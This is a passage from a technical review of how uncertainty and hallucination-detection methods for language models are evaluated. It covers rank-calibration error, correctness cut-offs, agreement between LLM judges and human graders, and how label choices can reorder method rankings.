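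The cut-off also affects the level of AUARC and AUPRC more directly than it affects AUROC. Random uncertainty scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 at any base rate, but their AUARC and AUPRC are about equal to the base rate. If a stricter cut-off lowers the base rate from 70% to 50%, random scores fall from about 0.7 to 0.5 on both. Huang and colleagues make the related objection that any method gets a high AUARC when the model answers nearly everything well. They extend this objection to AUROC, where it is weaker because random scores still get about 0.5.

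### The rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues proposed the rank-calibration error (RCE) to avoid the cut-off. It starts from the principle that answers with higher uncertainty should be worse on average. Let reg(u) be the average grade of answers with uncertainty u. If reg(u) always falls as u rises, the answers in the lowest 10% for uncertainty are also in the top 10% for expected grade, and the same holds at every other percentage. The RCE is the average departure from this match:

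RCE = average over U of | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

Here U is the uncertainty of one randomly chosen answer and U′ is that of another. A value of 0 is perfect.

Nobody knows reg(u) exactly, so they estimate the error with bins:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and split them into bins of equal size. Huang and colleagues use 20 bins, which is about 566 answers per bin on TriviaQA.
2. Calculate the average uncertainty and the average grade in each bin.
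3. For each bin, find the share of the other bins that have the same or lower average uncertainty.
4. For each bin, find the share of the other bins that have the same or higher average grade.
5. Take the difference between these two shares, ignoring its sign, and average it over all answers.

An invented example with four bins shows the calculation:

| Bin | Average grade | Share of other bins with the same or lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with the same or higher grade | Difference |
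|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least uncertain) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 (most uncertain) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bins 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, since the more uncertain one has the better answers. The RCE is the average of the last column, 0.17.

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with ROUGE-L grades, negative log-likelihood had the lowest RCE at 0.038, followed by semantic entropy at 0.059. Eccentricity did badly, with an RCE of 0.151, partly because it gave high uncertainty to many good answers.

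The RCE depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it can compare measures that use different scales. This is an advantage over expected calibration error, which needs a confidence between 0 and 1. AUROC can also compare measures on different scales but, unlike the RCE, it needs a correctness cut-off.

### Order without size

The RCE measures whether average quality falls as uncertainty rises, but not by how much. Suppose one method's four bins, from least to most uncertain, have average grades of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another's have 0.95, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.05. The first method has a perfect RCE of 0, although its most and least uncertain answers are almost equally good. Most users would prefer the second method despite its RCE of 0.17, because withholding its most uncertain quarter would remove nearly all the worst answers.

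The two methods in the earlier six-answer example show another drawback of dropping the cut-off. With two answers per bin, method A's bins have average grades of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.10, and method B's have 0.95, 0.10 and 0.55, so both methods have an RCE of 0.33. A had the higher AUROC under a lenient cut-off and B under a strict one, so someone who knew whether half-right answers were acceptable could use AUROC, but not RCE, to choose between them.

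Averaging the grades also makes the ranking of bins depend on how the scale is spaced. A bin where half the answers score 1 and half score 0 averages 0.50, so it ranks above a bin where every answer scores 0.45. If the grading function gave the 0.45 answers 0.55 instead, the bins would swap places, even though the answers would still be in the same order. As with model averages, a bin's average grade equals its pass rate averaged over all cut-offs. The RCE therefore replaces one arbitrary cut-off with equal weight on every part of the scale.

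The binned estimate also has weaknesses, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse its statistical behaviour thoroughly. The formula gives a measure with no information an RCE of 0.5, but the expected estimate with 20 bins is about 0.35 because chance differences would put the bins in a random order. The same noise raises the RCE of good measures when there is less data. With ROUGE-L grades, using only a fifth of the TriviaQA questions raised negative log-likelihood's RCE from 0.038 to 0.061 and semantic entropy's from 0.059 to 0.098. The order of these two measures did not change, but RCE values from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

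Ties can also add to the error. If three of four bins have the same average uncertainty, chance differences in their grades give an RCE of 0.25, even when the uncertainty measure is correct. This could particularly affect the degree measure, which gave the same percentile to about half of the example questions in the appendix. Its RCE with ROUGE-L grades fell from 0.210 to 0.059 when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, rose from 0.5 to 1.5. A higher temperature makes identical answers less common, so fewer ties may explain part of the improvement.

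### Changing the grading function

The RCE still depends on the correctness function. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5:

| Measure | RCE with ROUGE-L | RCE with METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.041 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.050 | 0.234 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.207 | 0.208 |
| Degree | 0.210 | 0.211 |
| Eccentricity | 0.214 | 0.215 |

Semantic entropy falls from second place to last when METEOR replaces ROUGE-L. At a temperature of 1.0, negative log-likelihood also loses first place under METEOR, where it scores 0.146 and the degree and eigenvalue measures score 0.131.

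Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the RCE as relatively stable across grading functions, citing four RCE values for negative log-likelihood on TriviaQA that range from 0.037 to 0.065. But those values match their results for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Their full TriviaQA results are 0.039 with BERT similarity, 0.038 with ROUGE-L, 0.039 with ROUGE-1 (which counts shared single words) and 0.146 with METEOR. They accept that rankings can sometimes change, and suggest averaging each measure's rank over many settings. An average rank is easier to report, but it depends on which settings the evaluator includes.

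METEOR's treatment of short answers may explain the difference. Its original formula gives a perfect one-word answer only 0.5 and a perfect two-word answer 0.94, because it penalises matches that do not form longer runs of words. One-word answers also tend to have a high probability, since fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. Measures based on token probabilities would then assign low uncertainty to correct answers with mediocre METEOR scores. This fits the table, where the two measures that use token probabilities get much worse and the three that use agreement between answers barely change.

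A further experiment suggests that the disorder was systematic. Huang and colleagues used half of the data to find the average METEOR grade for each range of semantic entropy, then replaced the semantic entropy scores in the other half with these averages. The RCE fell from 0.234 to 0.058, which would be unlikely if chance had caused most of the disorder.

### Later uses and criticisms

Researchers have adopted the RCE, usually alongside older measures. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the standard calibration measures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a response to right-or-wrong accuracy, which often suits language models badly.

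*MCQA-Eval* (2025) reports both RCE and expected calibration error, and the two can disagree about which method is best. For Llama 2 on one question set, asking the model whether its answer was true gave the worst RCE of six methods, 0.084, but the best expected calibration error, 0.010. Huang and colleagues had proved that such disagreements are possible, because a confidence score can be close to the true accuracy on average without separating good answers from bad ones.

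The most direct challenge comes from a reanalysis of Huang and colleagues' own data. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, used a different measure without a cut-off, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), which for continuous grades is a weighted average of AUROC over all cut-offs. Higher is better for the CMA and lower is better for the RCE. On TriviaQA with ROUGE-L grades, the two measures pick different winners:

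| Model | Measure | RCE | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Negative log-likelihood | 0.038 | 0.783 |
| GPT-3.5 | Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.791 |
| Llama 2 chat | Negative log-likelihood | 0.024 | 0.750 |
| Llama 2 chat | Semantic entropy | 0.034 | 0.777 |

Semantic entropy's lead on the CMA is small for GPT-3.5 but statistically significant for both models. Removing the cut-off therefore does not settle which measure is better. Walz and colleagues find the CMA easier to interpret because random uncertainty scores give 0.5 and it equals AUROC when the grades are already yes-or-no. The CMA also depends on the grading function, and with METEOR, negative log-likelihood has the lowest CMA of the five measures they tested on GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers.

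The choice between AUROC and the RCE often matters less when many methods are compared. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty methods on four tasks with three models. The absolute correlation between the AUROC and RCE rankings was between 0.89 and 0.96 in ten of the twelve combinations. It was 0.72 and 0.74 in the other two, both on short factual questions. However, three of the four tasks had yes-or-no labels from the start, so only one tests what happens when the RCE avoids a cut-off.

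In that task, called LongWiki, models wrote long answers and a judge checked each claim against Wikipedia. The grade combined the share of claims that had support with the number of supported claims, up to 32. Agnimo and colleagues recalculated AUROC at several cut-offs. The results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 include sequence probability, which ranks answers exactly as negative log-likelihood does:

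| Cut-off | Answers that pass, of 1,999 | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,006 | 0.562 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 270 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 0.566 | 0.678 |
| 0.9 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Semantic entropy overtakes sequence probability at the strictest cut-off, 0.7, the opposite of what happened on TriviaQA. But only 26 answers pass at that cut-off, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.06 and the reversal could be due to chance. For the 7-billion-parameter version, sequence probability leads at all three cut-offs.

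Evaluators still use single cut-offs. To calculate AUROC, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) averages a model's performance over repeated attempts at each question, then gives the question a label of 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

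## Correctness functions checked against human graders, and how the choice can be exploited

The TriviaQA results show that the ranking of uncertainty methods can depend on the cut-off, but not which cut-off gives the right labels. One way to find out is to have people grade the same answers. Santilli and colleagues did this for 450 answers within a larger comparison that varied only the correctness function. They tested seven functions and eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets, with answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters each. The ranking changes mentioned earlier appear even when results are averaged over all the models and datasets.

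### Cut-offs in published work

Santilli and colleagues list the functions and cut-offs that earlier papers on uncertainty used:

| Correctness function | What it measures | Listed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (F1) | Shared words in the same order | 0.5 in four papers, 0.1 to 1.0 in two |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | Shared words in any order | 0.1 to 1.0 in one |
| Token F1 | Shared words in any order | 0.3 in one |
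| SentenceBERT | Similarity of the texts' numerical representations | 0.9 in one |
| AlignScore | A trained model's score for factual consistency | 0.5 in one |

The first row wrongly lists 0.5 as the threshold for *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy. Its main results count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, and 0.5 appears only in a robustness check. Of the two papers listed with a range, *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) used 0.3 for its main results and varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 as a check, while *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports AUROC at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

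Kuhn and colleagues concluded from their check that the choice mattered little. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 with the cut-off at 0.3, 0.835 at 0.5 and 0.828 with exact match. Length-normalised entropy, a rival method, had 0.802, 0.810 and 0.808 respectively. Semantic entropy also stayed ahead on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, but its lead fell from 0.014 with the cut-off at 0.3 to 0.002 with exact match.

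This is evidence that rankings can stay the same when the cut-off changes. However, the check covers only two methods, and both calculate an entropy from the same sampled answers. They are likely to make similar mistakes, so their ranking is less likely to reverse than the ranking of two methods that work differently.

### Agreement with human graders

Santilli and colleagues took 150 questions from each of three datasets and had a Qwen model answer them. Four people graded each answer as equivalent or not equivalent to the reference. The researchers then measured how well each correctness function agreed with each set of human grades, using Cohen's kappa:

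κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person accepts half the answers and a function rejects all of them. They agree on 50%, but chance agreement is also 50%, so kappa is 0.

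| Correctness function | Cut-off | Kappa with the human graders |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human grader | none | 0.83–0.86 |

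Two of the cut-offs from earlier papers, 0.5 for ROUGE-L and 0.9 for SentenceBERT, gave nearly every answer the same label, so their agreement with human graders was no better than chance. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

The graders were told to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference. Kappa therefore measures agreement about whether an answer matches the reference. If the reference is wrong, the judge and four human graders can all give the same wrong label.

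### Why the best cut-off moves

The low agreement for ROUGE-L comes largely from answer length. Santilli and colleagues asked the models for one brief but complete sentence, while reference answers are often only a word or two. If an answer of n words contains all k words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L score is 2k/(n + k). It reaches the cut-off τ only if

n ≤ k(2/τ − 1)

This gives the longest fully correct answer that can pass:

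| Cut-off | One-word reference | Two-word reference | Four-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 words | 38 words | 76 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 11 words | 22 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 6 words | 12 words |

With a cut-off of 0.5 and a one-word reference, almost any complete sentence fails, even a correct one. With a lower cut-off, these sentences pass, but so do wrong answers that share words with the reference. If the reference is "12 March 1962", the wrong answer "He was born on 14 March 1962" scores 0.40 and passes at cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3. A benchmark with many dates therefore needs a different cut-off from one with many names, where wrong answers often share no words with the reference. Santilli and colleagues found that the cut-off that agreed best with human graders differed between SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

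Answer length also explains why Kuhn and colleagues found much better agreement with human grading when they used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. They graded 200 answers by hand on each dataset, and the ROUGE-L labels matched theirs for 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. Their TriviaQA prompt began with ten examples of very short answers, which encouraged the model to answer briefly too.

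However, percentage agreement can make a rule look closer to human grading than kappa does. The ROUGE-L rule accepted 82% of all CoQA answers. If the human graders accepted the same share, chance agreement would be 70%, and 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63. For TriviaQA, where the rule accepted 51%, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.92.

Some correctness functions, such as ROUGE-L recall, are less sensitive to the threshold. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order, so extra words do not lower it. A model can exploit this by listing several candidate answers. For example, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" gets a perfect score when the reference is "Wout Weghorst".

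AlignScore agreed closely with human graders across thresholds and datasets because it gave correct and incorrect answers clearly different scores. But it may not work as well everywhere. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, by Ielanskyi and colleagues, found that AlignScore ranked uncertainty methods differently from all the other correctness functions. They used its smaller model with default settings and suggest that adjusting these might help.

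The cut-off can also matter when a judge returns a graded score. *MCQA-Eval* used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to science questions and compared six methods that use the answering model's internal probabilities. Sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole answer, ranked third at a cut-off of 0.5, fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9. In a separate test on CoQA, one version of the eccentricity measure could rank first or last depending on the cut-off.

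### When length affects both the label and the method

Poor labels are most harmful when they share a bias with an uncertainty method. Sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities, falls as the answer gets longer, and so does ROUGE-L. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer has a probability of 0.28. If the reference is one word and each token is a word, correct answers of those lengths score 0.50 and 0.15 on ROUGE-L.

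With a cut-off of 0.3, the longer answer counts as incorrect and has the higher uncertainty. AUROC counts this as a success for sequence probability, although both answers are right.

Santilli and colleagues measured these relationships with rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values. In the table, a higher score for a method means more confidence:

| Score | Correlation with answer length | With ROUGE-L labels at 0.1 | With ROUGE-L labels at 0.5 | With judge labels |
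|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Number of tokens | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Sequence probability looks excellent with ROUGE-L labels and weak with the judge's labels. ROUGE-L labels have the opposite effect on perplexity, which averages over tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities. Perplexity indicates slightly more certainty for longer answers, so ROUGE-L labels make it look useless or worse.

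A method can also learn the bias from its training labels. Santilli and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. When a probe was trained on ROUGE-L labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, but when it was trained on judge labels, there was no correlation. The ROUGE-L probe had apparently learned mostly to detect long answers.

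The clearest sign of a problem was that length alone, measured in tokens or characters, was competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and similarity functions but came last under the LLM judge. Length doesn't measure whether a fact is right, so its good results must come mostly from the labels those functions assign.

### How label errors change AUROC

Not every label error favours a particular method. Suppose the errors are unrelated to a method's uncertainty scores, apart from any link through whether the answer is truly correct. Let A be the method's true AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are correct. To calculate the measured AUROC, draw one answer from each labelled group. There are four possibilities:

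| Answer labelled correct | Answer labelled incorrect | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | Truly incorrect | a(1 − b) | A |
| Truly incorrect | Truly correct | (1 − a)b | 1 − A |
| Truly correct | Truly correct | ab | 0.5 |
| Truly incorrect | Truly incorrect | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

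measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, a − b. The order of the methods stays the same as long as a is greater than b, which means that an answer labelled correct is more likely to be right than one labelled incorrect. Santilli and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the same four cases. They describe the measured AUROC in this situation as "noisy but unbiased", which is true only of the ranking, because the AUROC values themselves are too close to 0.5.

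When the gaps between methods are smaller, their ranking is more likely to reverse by chance in a limited sample. When *MCQA-Eval* added random noise to correctness scores, the ranking of six methods became unstable as the noise increased, even though the noise did not favour any of them.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

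This is the same as 0.5 + (1 − 2p)(A − 0.5), so it agrees with the general formula when a − b equals 1 − 2p. To test when that holds, let π be the share of answers that are truly correct. After the flips, the share labelled correct is q = π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p. Then a = π(1 − p)/q and b = πp/(1 − q), which gives

a − b = (1 − 2p) × π(1 − π) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

The last part equals 1 only if π is 0.5 (leaving aside the trivial case of no flips). The simple formula therefore needs balanced classes, an assumption that Ielanskyi and colleagues make in their appendix. With unbalanced classes, random flips always move q closer to 0.5 than π, so the real damage is greater than the formula predicts. For a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 and labels that flip 10% of the time, the results are:

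| Truly correct answers | Shrinking factor, a − b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

If a model gets 10 out of 100 questions right, a grader that flips 10% of the labels will mark 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones as correct, so half of the answers labelled correct are wrong. The same grader can therefore do much more damage on a very hard or very easy benchmark than on one where the model gets half the questions right.

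A cut-off that is too strict errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, which raises b, and one that is too lenient errs mostly by accepting incorrect answers, which lowers a. In Feng and colleagues' study, all the answers that exact match accepted were correct, but so were 48 of the 74 it rejected. So a is 1, b is 0.65, and a − b is 0.35. If those errors were unrelated to a method's scores, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.61.

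### Errors that favour one method

Label errors can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data if they are related to the methods' scores. Suppose half of 50 short answers and half of 50 long answers are correct. A strict word-overlap cut-off accepts the 25 correct short answers and rejects the other 75, including the 25 correct long ones.

Method L uses only length and treats long answers as more uncertain. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Method M ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.7.

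Under the strict labels, method L ties on every pair that includes one of the 25 short wrong answers and correctly orders every pair that includes one of the 50 long answers. Its measured AUROC is (25 × 0.5 + 50 × 1) ÷ 75 = 0.83. Of the 75 rejected answers, 50 are truly wrong and 25 are truly right, so method M's measured AUROC is (50 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.5) ÷ 75 = 0.63, which is 0.20 lower than method L's even though M is useful and L is useless.

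If a correctness function tends to accept wrong answers when the uncertainty method is confident, or reject right answers when the method is uncertain, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. Santilli and colleagues point out that length is only one possible cause of these patterns. Rare words, for example, could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

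Ielanskyi and colleagues give a second formula for labels that are wrong on particular answers, but it does not fully cover this case. It assumes that a method orders pairs at chance when exactly one of the two labels is wrong. In the example, each such pair has a short correct answer with the right label and a long correct answer with the wrong one. Method L orders all of these pairs in agreement with the labels, so the formula would underestimate its advantage.

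### Searching for a flattering correctness function

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labels that suit a favoured method. They compared 14 methods on several question-answering datasets and counted how often each ranked in the top three. They used results averaged over several LLM judges as a reference. Then, for each method, they searched for the correctness function and settings that most improved its rank.

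| Method | Share of top-three places, reference | Share after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability scores an answer by its least likely token. It went from ranking in the top three in one setting out of eight to doing so in half of them, with no change to the method or the answers. If rankings were random, each method would be in the top three in about 21% of settings, so a search could make a below-average method look like one of the best. Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. The exception was TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that affect the answer's meaning.

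Some of the gain comes from picking the best of many noisy results, as in the clinical studies that tried several cut-offs. The two columns may also cover slightly different sets of experiments, because every reference value is a multiple of 1/16 but 0.444 and 0.333 are not. The search still shows that the freedom to choose is large enough to matter, although it is not evidence that any researcher has used it dishonestly.

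The choice of function can also cause errors by accident. Common implementations of ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, return 0 if either text has fewer than two words. BLEU, another overlap score, has a minimum of four words. Many reference answers have only one or two words, so these functions can mark even a perfect answer wrong.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unstable results make unfair comparisons and false progress possible. As one protection, they recommend reporting AUROC for different parameter values. This would expose a choice that favors one method, but readers would still have to decide which ranking to trust when the rankings conflict.

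### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose replacing the single judge with several. They collected verdicts from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models of various sizes, using two prompts and two sampling temperatures. They calculated a method's AUROC for each set of verdicts, then averaged the results. Judging all the experiments cost about $40.

A single judge's AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or about ±0.08 for a 95% interval, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges reportedly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

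The halving is weaker evidence than it looks. To estimate the spread for four judges, the researchers drew four results at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of 14. Averaging independent draws divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of draws, so four draws must halve it. Because the calculation uses the pool's average as the target, it cannot show whether that average is wrong.

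Averaging AUROC values across judges also doesn't correct the shrinkage towards 0.5. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 10% of answers and the classes are balanced. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74 with each judge, so the average would also be 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer would cut the error rate to 2.8% and raise the measured AUROC to 0.78.

Voting works this well only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three accept the same wrong answer, neither a vote nor an average can correct it. *MCQA-Eval* warns that dropping the answers on which judges disagree, instead of voting on them, could make the remaining sample unrepresentative.

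Judges did share errors in one of Ielanskyi and colleagues' own tests, which used COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as limits on the form of a text. Each task comes with one example solution, but a completely different text can also satisfy the rules. The standard prompt asked judges whether an answer meant the same as the example, which led them to reject valid answers. Only the largest judges, with a revised prompt, produced rankings of the uncertainty methods that were at all similar to those from the exact checks.

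Faulty references are another shared source of error. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious problems in most of them. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", probably a damaged version of "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. Disagreement can help researchers find such questions, but it doesn't reveal wrong references that every judge accepts.

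A judge can also share errors with an uncertainty method. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same model grades the answers and helps calculate the uncertainty. They think the effect is limited because judges make few errors, and they advise checking a judge against human graders before using it on a new task.

### Exact checks

Tasks whose answers a program can verify don't need judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two such benchmarks, COLLIE and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench consists of Python programming problems with unit tests, which run the code and check what it does.

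This removes errors caused by comparing wording, but it does not always remove the cut-off. Their BigCodeBench labels count a program as correct only if it passes every test. That is a cut-off of 1.0 on the share of tests passed, so a program that fails one test counts the same as one that fails them all. The tests can also miss faults they were not written to find.

The larger limitation is that results may not transfer between tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best uncertainty method depended on the type of task. Exact labels for code can show which method best detects faulty programs, but not which one best detects false statements about history.

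*MCQA-Eval* gets exact labels for factual questions from multiple-choice tests. It inserts each option into an ordinary question-and-answer prompt as if the model had written it, then measures the model's confidence in it. The test's answer key shows which option is correct, so the labels require no judge or cut-off. *MCQA-Eval* ranked the six methods of measuring confidence from internal probabilities in the same order as GPT-4o-mini's grades did at a cut-off of 0.9. For six methods based on agreement between answers, the two rankings differed only in that third and fourth place were swapped.

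That match does not show that 0.9 is the right cut-off. The inserted options may also be unlike anything the model would write, and *MCQA-Eval* presents the approach as a supplement to tests on the model's own answers. The approach applies only to methods that score a particular answer, not those that give one uncertainty value for the whole question.

### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues' last proposal is to summarise results from many tasks and models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each uncertainty method starts at 1,000 points. The procedure repeatedly picks one experiment and two methods at random, and the method with the higher AUROC takes points from the other. Beating a much higher-rated method earns more points. After 100,000 rounds the ratings settle, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 that the higher-rated method will do better in a randomly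 chosen experiment.

A rating can compare methods tested on different but overlapping sets of tasks, which is difficult with average ranks. A rating also makes it harder to highlight only the favourable rows of a large table.

However, Elo ignores the size of a win. Suppose method A beats B by 0.001 AUROC in nine experiments and loses by 0.20 in the tenth. A's rating would settle about 380 points above B's, although B's average AUROC is 0.019 higher. The nine wins could easily be due to chance. Ratings also depend on which experiments are included, so a researcher could still favour a method by adding more tasks that suit it.

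The ratings also cannot correct biased labels. If word-overlap labels favour sequence probability in most of the experiments, sequence probability will win most of its comparisons, and its high rating will reflect the same length bias.

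## Hallucination detectors rescored with a different definition of correct

Researchers who build hallucination detectors have often used the same word-overlap labels as those who compare uncertainty methods. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) scored six detectors twice on the same answers, once with ROUGE-L labels at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with labels from an LLM judge. Across two models and two kinds of prompt, the best detector changed with the labels in three of the four combinations.

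### Six detectors and two sets of labels

The answers came from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, both open-weight models. The questions, between 3,610 and 4,150 per dataset, came from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations.

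Three of the detectors are perplexity, length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy. The other three use the model's internal activations. EigenScore draws several answers and measures how widely their activations spread, while LogDet makes a similar calculation from a single answer. eRank, which the researchers adapted for this purpose, estimates how many dimensions the activations fill:

eRank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

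Here pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k. The eRank is 4 if the activations vary equally in four directions and 1 if they vary in only one.

These are the average AUROC values for Llama when the prompt contained no example answers:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Rank | Judge labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 1 | 0.638 | 4 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 2 | 0.686 | 3 |
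| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 3 | 0.760 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 4 | 0.725 | 2 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 5 | 0.617 | 5 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 6 | 0.520 | 6 |

With ROUGE-L labels, the top three detectors are within 0.014 of each other, so their order means little. With judge labels, semantic entropy scores 0.122 higher than eRank. Janiak and colleagues report that eRank looked promising in their early tests with ROUGE, and present it as an example of how the metric can mislead people who develop new methods.

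For Mistral, EigenScore beat semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels (0.817 to 0.782) but lost to it with judge labels (0.656 to 0.712). Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt narrowed most of the gaps between scores under the two sets of labels, probably because the models' answers then looked more like the references. Mistral's best detector still changed, from eRank with ROUGE-L labels to semantic entropy with judge labels. Llama's best detector was perplexity with both sets of labels.

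The paper's conclusion describes steep drops "across all methods", which is too strong. All six averages fell for Mistral, but three of the six rose for Llama.

### The 45.9% drop

The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The difference of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, but the researchers divided it by the lower figure. In another table they divided by the starting value, so eRank's average fall for Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another.

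Neither percentage measures the change in AUROC well, because random scores already get 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. The 45.9% figure overstates the fall in AUROC but understates how much of the detector's apparent skill disappeared. Perplexity's drop is also an extreme case, since semantic entropy's average for Mistral kept about three-quarters of its lead.

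### Human grades for 200 answers

To find out which labels were better, three people graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The published results for the judge and for ROUGE-L fit only one set of counts:

| | LLM judge | ROUGE-L at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged, of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged by mistake, of 130 | 24 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
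| Kappa with the human grades | 0.723 | 0.142 |

Precision here is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that were flagged. The paper's abstract correctly gives ROUGE high recall and low precision, but the main text states the opposite. ROUGE-L caught as many hallucinations as the judge did, but it also flagged most of the correct answers.

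Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose many answers on which the two labels conflicted. At least one label must be wrong on each of these answers, so both labels, especially ROUGE-L, probably look worse than they would on a random sample. The kappa values are therefore not estimates for the whole dataset.

Based on the study's counts, the judge and ROUGE-L at 0.3 disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers, and the judge was right in at least 79% of those cases. That is good evidence for preferring this judge on Mistral's answers to these questions. The researchers did not repeat the check for Llama or for the other two question sets.

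### Length and repetition

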